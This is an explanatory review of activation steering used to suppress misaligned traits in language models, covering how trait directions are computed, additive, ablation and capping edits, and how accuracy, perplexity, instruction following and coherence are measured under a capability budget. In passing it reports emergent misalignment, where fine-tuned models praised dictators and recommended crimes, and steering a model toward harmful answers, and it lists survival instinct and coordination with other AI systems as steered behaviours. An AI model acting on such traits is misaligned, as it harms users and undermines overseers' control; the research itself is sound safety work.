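# Capability and coherence costs of steering language models away from misaligned traits

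## How steering away from a trait changes a model's activations

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful or less toxic, to change their tone, and to suppress unwanted traits such as malice, dishonesty or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The edit takes little computation, but too strong a push away from a trait can make a model answer wrongly where it used to answer correctly, repeat itself or stop making sense.

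### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 28 layers and vectors with 3,584 entries (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP then processes each token by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. As Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out, each part adds its output to what is already there (leaving aside a normalization step that matters later):

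h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. *VIAS* (2026), which develops a steering method for organisations, describes the residual stream as the running representation from which the model chooses its next token. An edit to the residual stream therefore affects every later layer and, through attention, the activations at later tokens.

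### Finding a direction for a trait

Steering a model away from a trait requires a direction in activation space associated with that trait. Researchers usually compute this direction as a difference of means. They average the model's activations when it shows the trait, then subtract the average of its activations when it does not.

d = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

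The common method for character traits comes from work on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues in 2025. It uses five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other discourages it. The method also uses 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model answers every question under every prompt, which makes 200 answers. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer before taking the two means. The whole procedure can start from just a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

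Later work also uses the numbers five and 20, for example *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of short answers and their grading. The filtering varies more. A model does not always behave as prompted, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of answers only if a judge model rates the first at 50 or more out of 100 for the trait and the second below 50. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also discards samples that the judge rates as incoherent.

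Filtering leaves a more basic problem because subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. If the malicious answers are also shorter, or more often about politics, d will include those differences too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately skewed the examples for ten concepts from a steering benchmark so that about 90% came from one group of topics. They then computed directions with a close variant of the difference of means. The cosine similarity between these directions and the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means parallel), and the steering score fell by 46%.

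Careful extraction can rule out some confounds. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) has the model write each response once under a neutral prompt. The model then reads that response twice, once after a prompt that makes the speaker reckless and once after a prompt that makes the speaker cautious. The response tokens are identical in both readings, so the difference in activations cannot come from their wording.

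### Three ways to edit an activation

Let v be the trait direction scaled to length one. The dot product h·v is then the component of an activation h along v. All three common edits change only this component.

**Additive steering** subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction at every chosen token:

h′ = h − αv

**Ablation** removes the component, whatever its size:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

**Activation capping** acts only when the component exceeds a limit τ, and then brings it back to that limit:

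h′ = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v

The capping formula is the same as the one in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), except that it takes a maximum where theirs takes a minimum. Their direction separates a model's default assistant character from other characters, and they wanted to keep the component along it high, so their formula sets a floor. Using a maximum sets a ceiling instead, which limits an unwanted trait.

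The formulas don't specify which layers or tokens to steer. Additive steering often acts at a single layer, whereas *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of unusual response patterns in language models, ablates the direction at every layer so that no later layer can use information along it. Steering may apply to both the prompt and the text that the model generates, or only to the generated text.

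Training-time methods aim to change the weights so that the finished model doesn't need its activations edited when it generates text. Some of these methods also edit activations during training to shape what the model learns. Nadaf removes a set of persona directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, and preventative steering adds the unwanted direction so that the weights are less likely to encode it.

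### What happens to a token that never showed the trait

Suppose one token has a component of 4 along the trait direction, and another, perhaps a comma or a digit in the middle of a sum, has a component of 0.5. The additive edit subtracts 6, and the cap is 1.5.

| Edit | First token | Second token | Distance each token moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Additive, subtract 6 | −2 | −5.5 | 6 and 6 |
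| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 4 and 0.5 |
| Upper cap at 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 and 0 |

Additive steering shifts both tokens' components along the trait direction by the same amount. The first token's component goes from clearly positive to mildly negative, which is roughly the intended result. The second token's component starts near zero and ends up further from zero than the first token's was before steering. If ordinary text on this model gives components between, say, −1 and 5, the later layers now have to process a value that did not occur in training. A smaller coefficient would shift the second token less but leave more of the trait in the first.

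Ablation changes the second token less here, but only because that token's component was already close to zero, which isn't guaranteed. If neutral text on some model had an average component of 3, setting the component to zero would move every neutral token by about 3.

A cap's effect also depends on where ordinary text lies along the direction. A cap of 0.3 instead of 1.5 would have changed the second token too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a related rule, which corrects a token only when its component along an honesty direction falls below a threshold. On Llama-3.3-70B, tokens from ordinary benchmark prompts lay around or below the threshold, so the rule edited them as though they were dishonest, and the model's benchmark results got worse.

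Changing a token does not necessarily make the output worse. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a control that ablated a random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 completions in one run and 44 out of 50 in another, while the behavior under study persisted. Almost any edit to the residual stream will change some words, so whether the new words are worse must be measured separately.

### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

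The effect of a given steering strength depends on the typical length (norm) of the activations. Each part of a layer receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream, which largely removes the original length, so the edit's effect depends on its size relative to the rest of the vector. At a steering strength of 6, the edit is 15% of the activation's length if the norm is 40, but only 3% if the norm is 200.

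Norms do vary this much within a single model. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, an older model with 48 layers. At that rate, the norm grows nearly fivefold from layer 5 to layer 41, so the same coefficient would be almost five times as strong, relative to the stream, at layer 5 as at layer 41. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same kind of growth in Gemma 2 2B, where large coefficients applied at early layers lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

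The problem is worse when comparing models, because the length of the trait direction also varies. Many studies add the raw difference d without scaling it to length one, so the size of the push is the coefficient times the length of d. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the raw direction's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size. Under the conventional set-up, larger models looked steadily easier to steer. This trend disappeared when they put the edits on a common scale. It also disappeared when they instead changed the measure of success, or chose the layer and strength for each model on held-out concepts, so the units were one of several faults that together produced the trend.

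The remedy is to report relative strength:

relative strength = (norm of the edit) / (typical activation norm at that layer)

Raj estimates the denominator as the mean norm of unsteered activations on a calibration set. For additive steering with a unit direction, the relative strength is the absolute value of α divided by that mean. Ablation and capping have no coefficient, and their edits differ from token to token, so their strength has to be averaged over tokens. With a typical norm of 40, ablation in the example above has a relative strength of 0.1 at the first token and about 0.01 at the second.

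Using one typical norm per layer is mostly reasonable. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tested eight models on a set of factual questions and found that, after the first three layers, the standard deviation of the norms was at most 14.6% of their mean. But it measured only last tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that norms vary much more in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt has a quite different norm from the rest, which can distort an average that includes it.

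A fixed addition turns a short vector further than a long one, so even a well-chosen average doesn't show how far each token's vector turns. If the second token in the example has a norm of 40, subtracting 6 along the trait direction takes its cosine with that direction from 0.01 to −0.14. If its norm is 10, the same subtraction takes the cosine from 0.05 to −0.48. Xenos and colleagues avoid this unevenness by setting the strength as a fraction of each token's own norm.

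Some studies use a different unit for steering strength, which matters when comparing results. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with a fear direction, defines a strength of 1 as the observed gap between the model's average activations for threatening and neutral scenes. That gap measured 33 to 59, against residual norms of about 244 to 391. A strength of 1 relative to the residual norm would have been roughly seven times larger and, according to the paper, would probably have produced degenerate text. The gap between classes indicates how much of the trait signal an edit cancels, while the fraction of the norm indicates how much the edit disturbs the model. With either unit, a layer that works in one model may not be the right one in another, and Raj still had to select layers separately for each model.

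### Starting from a misaligned model

To test steering away from a trait, researchers need a model that shows it. They can prompt for the trait. Herbster and colleagues, for example, use system prompts to instruct the model to deflect questions about its own mistakes. Researchers can also produce the trait by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

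Many tests take the second route by using emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. According to Nadaf, the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so a misalignment rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

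*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves across topics far outside its training data, from the more familiar finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and make it comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, and researchers still disagree about why such narrow training data generalizes so broadly.

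These models suit steering experiments because they have a large, measurable fault to correct. Researchers usually measure it with Betley and colleagues' protocol, which counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. An edit that made the model produce only gibberish would therefore bring the misalignment rate to zero without correcting the fault.

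A given reduction in the trait therefore has to be judged alongside how much accuracy, fluency and coherence the model loses. It also matters what that loss shows about the steering direction. The loss may come from the size of the change to the activations, in which case an equally large change in a random direction would cause a similar loss. It may come from topic, style or length, which the difference of means picked up along with the trait. Or the model may use the same direction for the trait and for something worth keeping, in which case choosing better prompts would not separate them.

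## Choosing measures of accuracy, fluency, instruction following and coherence

Steering can leave a model's factual knowledge intact and still ruin its writing, so no single score measures all the damage. Most studies draw on four measures: MMLU for knowledge, perplexity for fluency, IFEval for instruction following, and a judge model's score for coherence.

### Multiple-choice accuracy

MMLU is a large set of four-option questions on academic subjects. The model usually answers with a single letter, and its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

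Multiple-choice questions are easy to get right under steering because the model only has to rank the correct letter above three others. An edit that lowers its confidence in all four letters by similar amounts doesn't change the score. Longer answers also leave more room for errors. If an edit gave every token an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a one-token answer would be sound 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer would be free of errors only about 13% of the time. Long answers do worse than this in practice, because the model conditions on its own earlier tokens and one bad token can lead to more.

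The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. If the researcher steers only the response tokens, the steering has acted on at most one position when the model picks its letter on a multiple-choice question, but it acts at every step of a long answer.

The same problem affects multiple-choice tests of the trait itself. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which looks for more efficient ways to choose steering settings, points out that steering in real use must hold throughout a full response. Raj found that some steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a two-option test cannot detect.

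MMLU can still detect serious damage, and a large drop in score is good evidence of harm. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a related method that adjusts learned features inside the model, and found that the multiple-choice accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from roughly two-thirds to under half. However, a steady score is only weak evidence that the model is unharmed.

### Perplexity

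Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. *Selective Steering* (2026) gives the standard formula for a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Steering studies use this formula for two tests. In one, the steered model writes a response and the unsteered model scores it, which shows how ordinary the new text looks. In the other, the steered model reads a fixed text written by people, which shows how much the edit disturbs its predictions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) ran the fixed-text test on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while suppressing fabrication. With a direction taken from the last token of the prompt, perplexity was 5.23, 7.28 and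 13.85 at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With a direction taken from response tokens, it was 7.99, 48.17 and 276. The numbers are easy to compare because every setting is scored on the same text. But the model never continues from its own output, so this test can't show whether it would fall into a loop.

Evaluators who score the model's own responses must choose which model does the scoring. Herbster and colleagues report cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, using the unsteered model as the scorer and giving it the prompt for good behavior. Without that prompt, the scorer would assign a higher probability to evasive answers than to honest ones. The same reasoning suggests that if fine-tuning misaligned the model, the scorer should be the model from before the fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues score only the first 50 tokens so that responses of different lengths are comparable, but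 this measure would miss responses that break down later.

A more serious weakness is that repetition lowers perplexity. Once a phrase has been repeated several times, the next repetition is easy to predict. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B fell from 60.5 to 19.6 when the steering strength rose tenfold, because the output had turned into repeated words such as "contentment".

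An average can also hide a minority of ruined answers. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, steered Qwen3-1.7B toward formal language at 0.6 of the activation norm. Perplexity was only 1.15 times its normal value, although one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop. An independent Llama model gave a similar ratio of 1.13, so the choice of scorer did not explain the low figure. Weaker steering toward formal or complex language brought perplexity below normal by making the text more generic. Pletenev therefore added a rule that rejects a setting if more than 5% of its completions are empty or have fewer than half of their four-word sequences unique.

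Perplexity can also err in the other direction. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that a creative or novel passage may score badly just because it is statistically rare.

### Instruction following

IFEval gives a model instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Scoring needs no judge model, so it takes little compute and is repeatable. However, the program checks only the stated constraint. A model told to write 300 words without commas could pass by repeating one phrase, so the score may not fall until steering impairs the model's counting and formatting.

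AlpacaEval covers more of what users want. It gives the model open-ended requests, and a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) used it on Llama 3.1 8B while steering away from toxicity, alongside perplexity and two measures of repetition. A win rate of 50% would mean the steered answers were as good as the unsteered ones. The table gives the win rates from two judges, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4.6.

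| Setting | Win rates | Perplexity | Repeated three-word sequences | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Full steering | 38.4% and 39.6% | 48.6 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Sparse steering (0.2, where 1 is full) | 39.6% and 42.3% | 27.2 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Sparse steering undid more than four-fifths of the rise in perplexity and most of the repetition. Win rates rose only slightly, within the reported spread of about three points. The judges still preferred the unsteered model's answers by a clear margin, a difference that fluency measures alone would mostly miss.

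### All four measures on the same models

Izawa and colleagues compared MMLU, perplexity, IFEval and coherence on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested three personas related to safety (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and three ordinary character types (humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeated character). They both added and subtracted each persona's vector, applying it at one layer to every response token.

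The models answered 20 questions that were not used to find the direction, each under the usual five pairs of contrasting system prompts, for a total of 200 samples per trait. The researchers averaged the results over five runs. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response for the trait and for coherence, using a coherence prompt that follows the earlier work on persona vectors. A score of 0 means the text is not valid English, and 50 means the answer makes some sense but rambles. A score of 100 means the model clearly understood the question and the answer contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion.

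For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the model could no longer write coherent text. Perplexity tracked this loss of coherence poorly. On Qwen, it worsened by a similar amount whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction, but coherence fell much faster when they added it. On Llama, perplexity tracked coherence more closely, but not exactly. IFEval scores declined modestly, at higher strengths than those at which coherence had already collapsed.

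In one set of samples, Qwen's advice on recycling scored 78.3 for coherence when it was prompted for humor but not steered. As the researchers added more of the humor direction, the score collapsed to 45.6, 10.7, 2.2 and finally 0.3, by which point the answer consisted largely of the word "like".

When Izawa and colleagues suppressed a trait, coherence held up under stronger steering and then fell less steeply than when they amplified it. This was true of all six personas in both models. Suppression still did damage when it was too strong. The researchers suggest that amplifying an extreme persona moves the model toward text unlike anything it normally produces, while suppression moves it toward neutral answers.

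Experiments that induce a trait therefore probably overstate how much capability and coherence a model loses when the trait is removed at the same strength. If the explanation is right, though, removal does less harm because it moves the model toward its usual text, not because it involves subtraction. The advantage might be smaller in a model whose usual text is already misaligned by fine-tuning.

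Coherence can also stay high while benchmark scores fall. At the settings that Herbster and colleagues chose for additive steering on Llama-3.3-70B, coherence was 89 for honesty and 87 for compassion, compared with 95 and 94 for the well-behaved model without steering. But scores on MMLU, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, all got worse. Steering at these settings also edited the prompt tokens, so it affected how the model processed each question as well as how it answered. That may explain part of the difference from Izawa and colleagues' results. The two groups also define "coherence" differently, which may explain another part.

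### What different judges count as coherence

Herbster and colleagues used a judge that rates only linguistic quality: fluency, logical structure, grammar and relevance. *Model vs. User* (2026) includes a rubric adapted from theirs. It places gibberish, heavy repetition and failure to respond in the lowest band, while a short, well-formed reply can score in the highest. The rubric does not mention invented facts. *Mind the Performance Gap* uses a five-point scale for organization and language. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), the judge is given the output but not the prompt.

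| Study | What the judge rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | Understanding of the question, with no hallucination or confusion | 0–100 |
| Herbster and colleagues | Fluency, structure, grammar and relevance | 1–100 |
| *Mind the Performance Gap* | Organization and language | 1–5 |
| *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* | Fluency and coherence of the output alone | 0–2 |

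Coherence scores depend on what the judge is told to assess and whether it sees the question. A polished paragraph about an invented court case can lose marks under Izawa and colleagues' judge prompt, but not under a rubric about grammar and structure. A polished answer to the wrong question would lose marks for relevance with Herbster and colleagues' judge, but could get full marks from a judge that never saw the question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by scoring topical relevance separately from linguistic coherence. In that study, linguistic coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

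The persona-vector prompt instructs the judge to ignore whether an answer is correct, but to reserve the top score for answers without hallucinations. Different judge models may apply these conflicting instructions differently. The conflict is a particular problem when steering away from hallucination, because successful steering may raise the coherence score just by reducing hallucinations, which would hide some of the damage to the writing.

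Style can affect the score too. Izawa and colleagues noticed that low-scoring responses often had words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. To check the judge, they had three people compare responses it scored above 80 with responses it scored between 10 and 30. The people agreed with the judge on 91.7% of comparisons overall and on 80% for the evil and "loser" personas. This supports using the judge to tell sound text from broken text, but not to distinguish between closer scores such as 85 and 75.

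For these reasons, a coherence score of 85 in one paper may describe worse text than an 80 in another. Even within one paper, the required level of coherence can change which method looks best. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods by how strongly they could make a model express a trait at a given coherence. When the required coherence was 80, a difference-of-means direction scored 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, the best of five constant-strength variants. When the required coherence was the level that prompting achieved, the same direction scored 34.8, the worst of the five.

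The most reliable way to compare two papers is to score their saved responses with the same judge and rubric. Where that's impossible, comparing each study's steered responses with its unsteered baseline at least shows how much the scores from its own judge changed.

### When broken text counts as safe

Coherence scores also serve as a filter. Betley and colleagues' protocol, for example, doesn't count answers with coherence scores below 50 as misaligned. This is useful because random words that happen to sound menacing are weak evidence of malice, but it also lets incoherent answers pass as safe.

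In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harm at five strengths. They gave the model 313 harmful requests at each strength and counted the responses that were both harmful and coherent. From the weakest strength to the strongest, the counts were 1, 27, 117, 40 and 0, although one would expect more harmful answers at higher strengths.

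At the top of the range, the model had become incoherent rather than safe again. Mean coherence fell from 94.05 at the weakest steering strength to 4.30 at the strongest, where only four responses passed the coherence threshold. The failed outputs were things like repeated formatting markers and nearly empty text, not refusals. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline as a recovery of safe behavior.

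The choice of denominator matters at the second-highest strength, where only 63 of the 313 responses were coherent and 40 of those were harmful. These harmful responses made up 13% of all responses but 63% of the coherent ones. Someone who saw only the 13% figure might conclude that misalignment had fallen by two-thirds from its peak of 37%.

The same arithmetic applies to steering away from a trait. Suppose a model gives 20 misaligned and 80 acceptable answers out of 100, all coherent. After an edit, it gives 8 misaligned answers, 40 acceptable ones and 52 incoherent ones. The misalignment rate has fallen from 20% to 8% over all answers, but only to 17% among coherent ones. The number of acceptable answers has halved. Both percentages are correct, but a reader needs all three counts to see what happened.

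Removing the filter doesn't solve the problem, because graders also misjudge broken text. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety models may classify degenerate output as successful steering. Average trait scores have a similar weakness, since a low score on broken text is weak evidence that the edit removed the trait. In Izawa and colleagues' recycling example, the humor score rose from 87.9 to 91.2 and then dropped to 55.9 as the text broke down, even though the researchers were still steering toward humor.

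### A minimum set of measures

A study that steers a model away from a trait should report at least the following, all at the same operating point (one choice of layer, strength and token positions) and beside the unsteered model's results.

1. The number of misaligned, acceptable and incoherent answers, out of all answers. These three counts prevent broken text from passing as safe text, and they let readers calculate the rate with either denominator.

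2. The coherence score of full-length responses, with the judge model and its whole prompt. The mean should come with the share of responses below the threshold, because a good average can conceal a few complete failures.

3. Repetition and the share of answers that never end. Both are cheap to compute, and they catch the loops that perplexity misses. *Selective Steering* also uses a compression ratio, which works because repetitive text compresses well.

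4. Perplexity of the responses under a fixed, well-behaved model. It catches text that is disordered without being repetitive, and it doesn't depend on a judge's idea of coherence. Values well below normal deserve as much attention as values above it.

5. MMLU together with a task that needs several written steps, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. MMLU makes results comparable with earlier work, but Raj found that GSM8K accuracy dropped by about 10 points on average at settings chosen to protect multiple-choice scores.

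6. IFEval together with a judged comparison on ordinary requests, such as AlpacaEval. IFEval shows whether the model still obeys exact constraints, and the comparison shows whether its answers are still useful. The requests should have nothing to do with the trait, since most of what a deployed model writes will not involve it either.

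## Sweeping the steering strength and setting a limit on lost capability

Most of these measures get worse as steering gets stronger, so a study that tests a single strength shows only one point on a trade-off curve. Steering half as hard might cause a much smaller loss. To address this, Raj sets a limit beforehand on how much accuracy the model may lose, then looks for the largest change in behavior within that limit.

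### Choosing a strength step by step

The study covers four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each test question has two answers, one of which shows the behavior. The behavior score is the model's probability for that answer divided by its total probability for both answers.

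Raj splits the questions for each behavior into three sets and proceeds as follows.

1. The first set supplies the directions. It holds between 204 and 900 questions per behavior, and Raj computes a difference of means between the two answers at every layer. Raj then rescales the directions so that all seven have the same length at a given layer.

2. The second set settles the layer. Raj steers each layer in turn with coefficients of −1 and +1 and finds where the two behavior scores differ most. Nine layers around that point then get a finer test, with coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Raj keeps the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions, without looking at capability.

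3. At that layer, Raj measures accuracy on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of a scene. Any coefficient whose worst loss exceeds the budget drops out. From the rest, Raj takes the one that changes the behavior most in the intended direction. This is normally the strongest one left, unless the effect peaks earlier. Zero is always among the options, so the procedure can end with a decision not to steer.

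4. Raj freezes the layer and the coefficient.

5. The frozen setting then faces the third set of behavior questions and a fresh set of capability questions. It survives if the change in behavior is still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks meet the budget again.

If a setting fails the last step, Raj doesn't go back and choose another, because that would turn the test into more tuning. But since Raj picks the layer before looking at capability, the procedure can miss a layer where steering has a slightly weaker effect but reduces capability much less.

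### The feasibility rule

The rule in the third step compares a cautious estimate of the damage with the budget ε:

L_k(α) = lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark k

C(α) = the smallest L_k(α) among the three benchmarks

α is feasible if C(α) ≥ −ε

To find each bound, Raj draws 10,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats, keeping each question's steered and unsteered results together, and recalculates the change in accuracy each time. The bound lies near the bottom of the resulting spread, so a strength passes only if a pessimistic estimate of the loss on the worst benchmark fits within the budget. For example, a measured fall of 0.5 percentage points with a lower bound of −1.6 would fail a budget of 1 point and pass a budget of 3.

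Taking the worst benchmark matters because the limiting benchmark differed between models. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three. An average would have let a gain on one benchmark offset a loss on another.

Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that an ordinary significance test can't show this, because a study may miss a difference if it is too small. A steering paper that reports no significant fall in MMLU has the same problem. Axelsson also wants researchers to justify the margin they choose. Raj's budgets of 1, 3 and 5 points are round numbers, so anyone applying the method would have to decide how much loss their users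 could tolerate.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. The third column is C(α), the lowest of the three bounds.

| Strength | Trait score | Worst-case benchmark change (points) | Selected at a budget of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | – |
| 0.5 | 28 | −0.8 | 1 point |
| 1 | 17 | −2.4 | 3 points |
| 1.5 | 9 | −4.6 | 5 points |
| 2 | 5 | −9.0 | – |

With a limit of 1 point of lost capability, only a strength of 0.5 is available, and most of the trait remains. A limit of 3 points allows a strength of 1, which more than halves the trait score, and a limit of 5 points allows 1.5. A strength of 2 loses more capability than any limit considered here allows.

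With each increase in steering strength, the model loses more accuracy for every point taken off the trait score. The first step lowers the trait score by 12 points and worst-case accuracy by 0.8 points, while the last lowers them by a further 4 and 4.4 points. For the same model and steering direction, a researcher who tested only a strength of 2 could report that steering is destructive, and one who tested only 0.5 could report that it does almost no harm.

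The grid is also coarse. At the 3-point budget, 0.6 points go unused, so a strength of 1.1 might have passed too.

### Tuning without a limit

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, also separated tuning from testing but set no limit on lost capability. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from sycophancy, using either a direction built for the purpose or ready-made directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They chose each steering strength by the size of its effect on one half of the questions, then kept it fixed for the tests. Between 12% and 15% of the test questions had appeared in the tuning set of another run. On Gemma, the purpose-built direction lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points from 59.7%.

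The tuning procedure went wrong for one role, the Pacifist. The researchers expected its direction to raise sycophancy, and the tuning gave a coefficient of 500 for Qwen. At that strength the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. A limit on lost capability would have ruled out that coefficient.

Kelkar and colleagues checked for damage on only 16 claims. Qwen still gave the correct fact for all of them when steered with the purpose-built, Skeptic or Judge direction. For test sets this small, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion. It puts the true accuracy behind a score of 16 out of 16 between about 81% and 100%, so the test could not have confirmed that the loss stayed within even a 5-point budget. Kelkar and colleagues describe general capability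 as untested.

### How many settings survived

Raj steered every behavior both up and down, which gives 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction at each budget.

| Budget | Left at zero | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

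Raj reports the shares of nonzero settings. The last column also counts the cases in which the procedure found no edit worth making. Including them makes the 1-point limit look much harder to meet, because only one combination in six ended with a usable edit. Raising the limit from 3 points to 5 added just three more combinations with a usable edit.

The changes in behavior held up on the second and third sets of questions, with mean gains of 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points across 109 distinct settings. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Capability held up less well, especially with a 1-point limit on lost capability, where 23 of 24 settings kept their effect on behavior but only nine passed the capability test. With a 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 passed the capability test.

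Which model looks easiest to steer safely depends on the limit on lost capability. Mistral had the best record with a 1-point limit, where four of its five nonzero settings survived, and the worst with a 3-point limit, where eight of 14 did. None of Llama 2's three settings survived with the 1-point limit.

These rates combine steering toward misaligned traits with steering away from them. Half of the combinations increase a behavior, although for corrigibility a decrease would be the unwelcome change. Izawa and colleagues found that suppressing a persona harmed coherence less than amplifying it, so the survival rate for removing misaligned traits alone could be higher than the combined rate.

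### Why a 1-point budget is hard to confirm

Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a comparison in which two models answer the same questions:

standard error = √(variance of the question-by-question differences / number of questions)

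Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 75 of 1,500 questions, about half for the better and half for the worse, so accuracy stays the same. The standard error is about 0.58 percentage points, which puts the lower end of a 95% interval at −1.13 points (1.96 standard errors below zero). The edit therefore fails a 1-point limit on lost accuracy even though it did no net damage. To pass with a measured change of zero, it would have to affect no more than 58 questions. The same 1.13-point margin is a little over a third of a 3-point limit.

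More questions would help, but by the same formula, this harmless edit would need about 5,250 to have a 90% chance of passing on one benchmark. MMLU has enough questions for that, but ARC-Challenge has only 2,590, and Raj already uses all of them, 1,418 for selection and 1,172 for the final test.

An edit must also pass on three benchmarks, and then again on new questions. Some settings stay within the 1-point limit in the first round because they happened to get favorable questions, and that luck does not carry over to the second round. Some of the 15 settings that failed on capability may therefore have done little harm, and a count of passes and failures can't distinguish them from any that did real harm.

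*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of language-model agents, shows the same problem. Four of six variants failed a non-inferiority test on 15 tasks only because the confidence interval was wider than the margin, and the study treats this as a sign of too little data. For steering, reporting the whole interval would let readers distinguish an excessive loss from an inconclusive test. If even the upper end shows a loss greater than 1 point, the edit has exceeded the budget. If the interval runs from −1.3 to +0.9, the test is inconclusive.

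### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Staying within the budget does not guarantee a small loss on tasks the budget leaves out. Raj tested the settings chosen under a 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss permitted on each protected benchmark.

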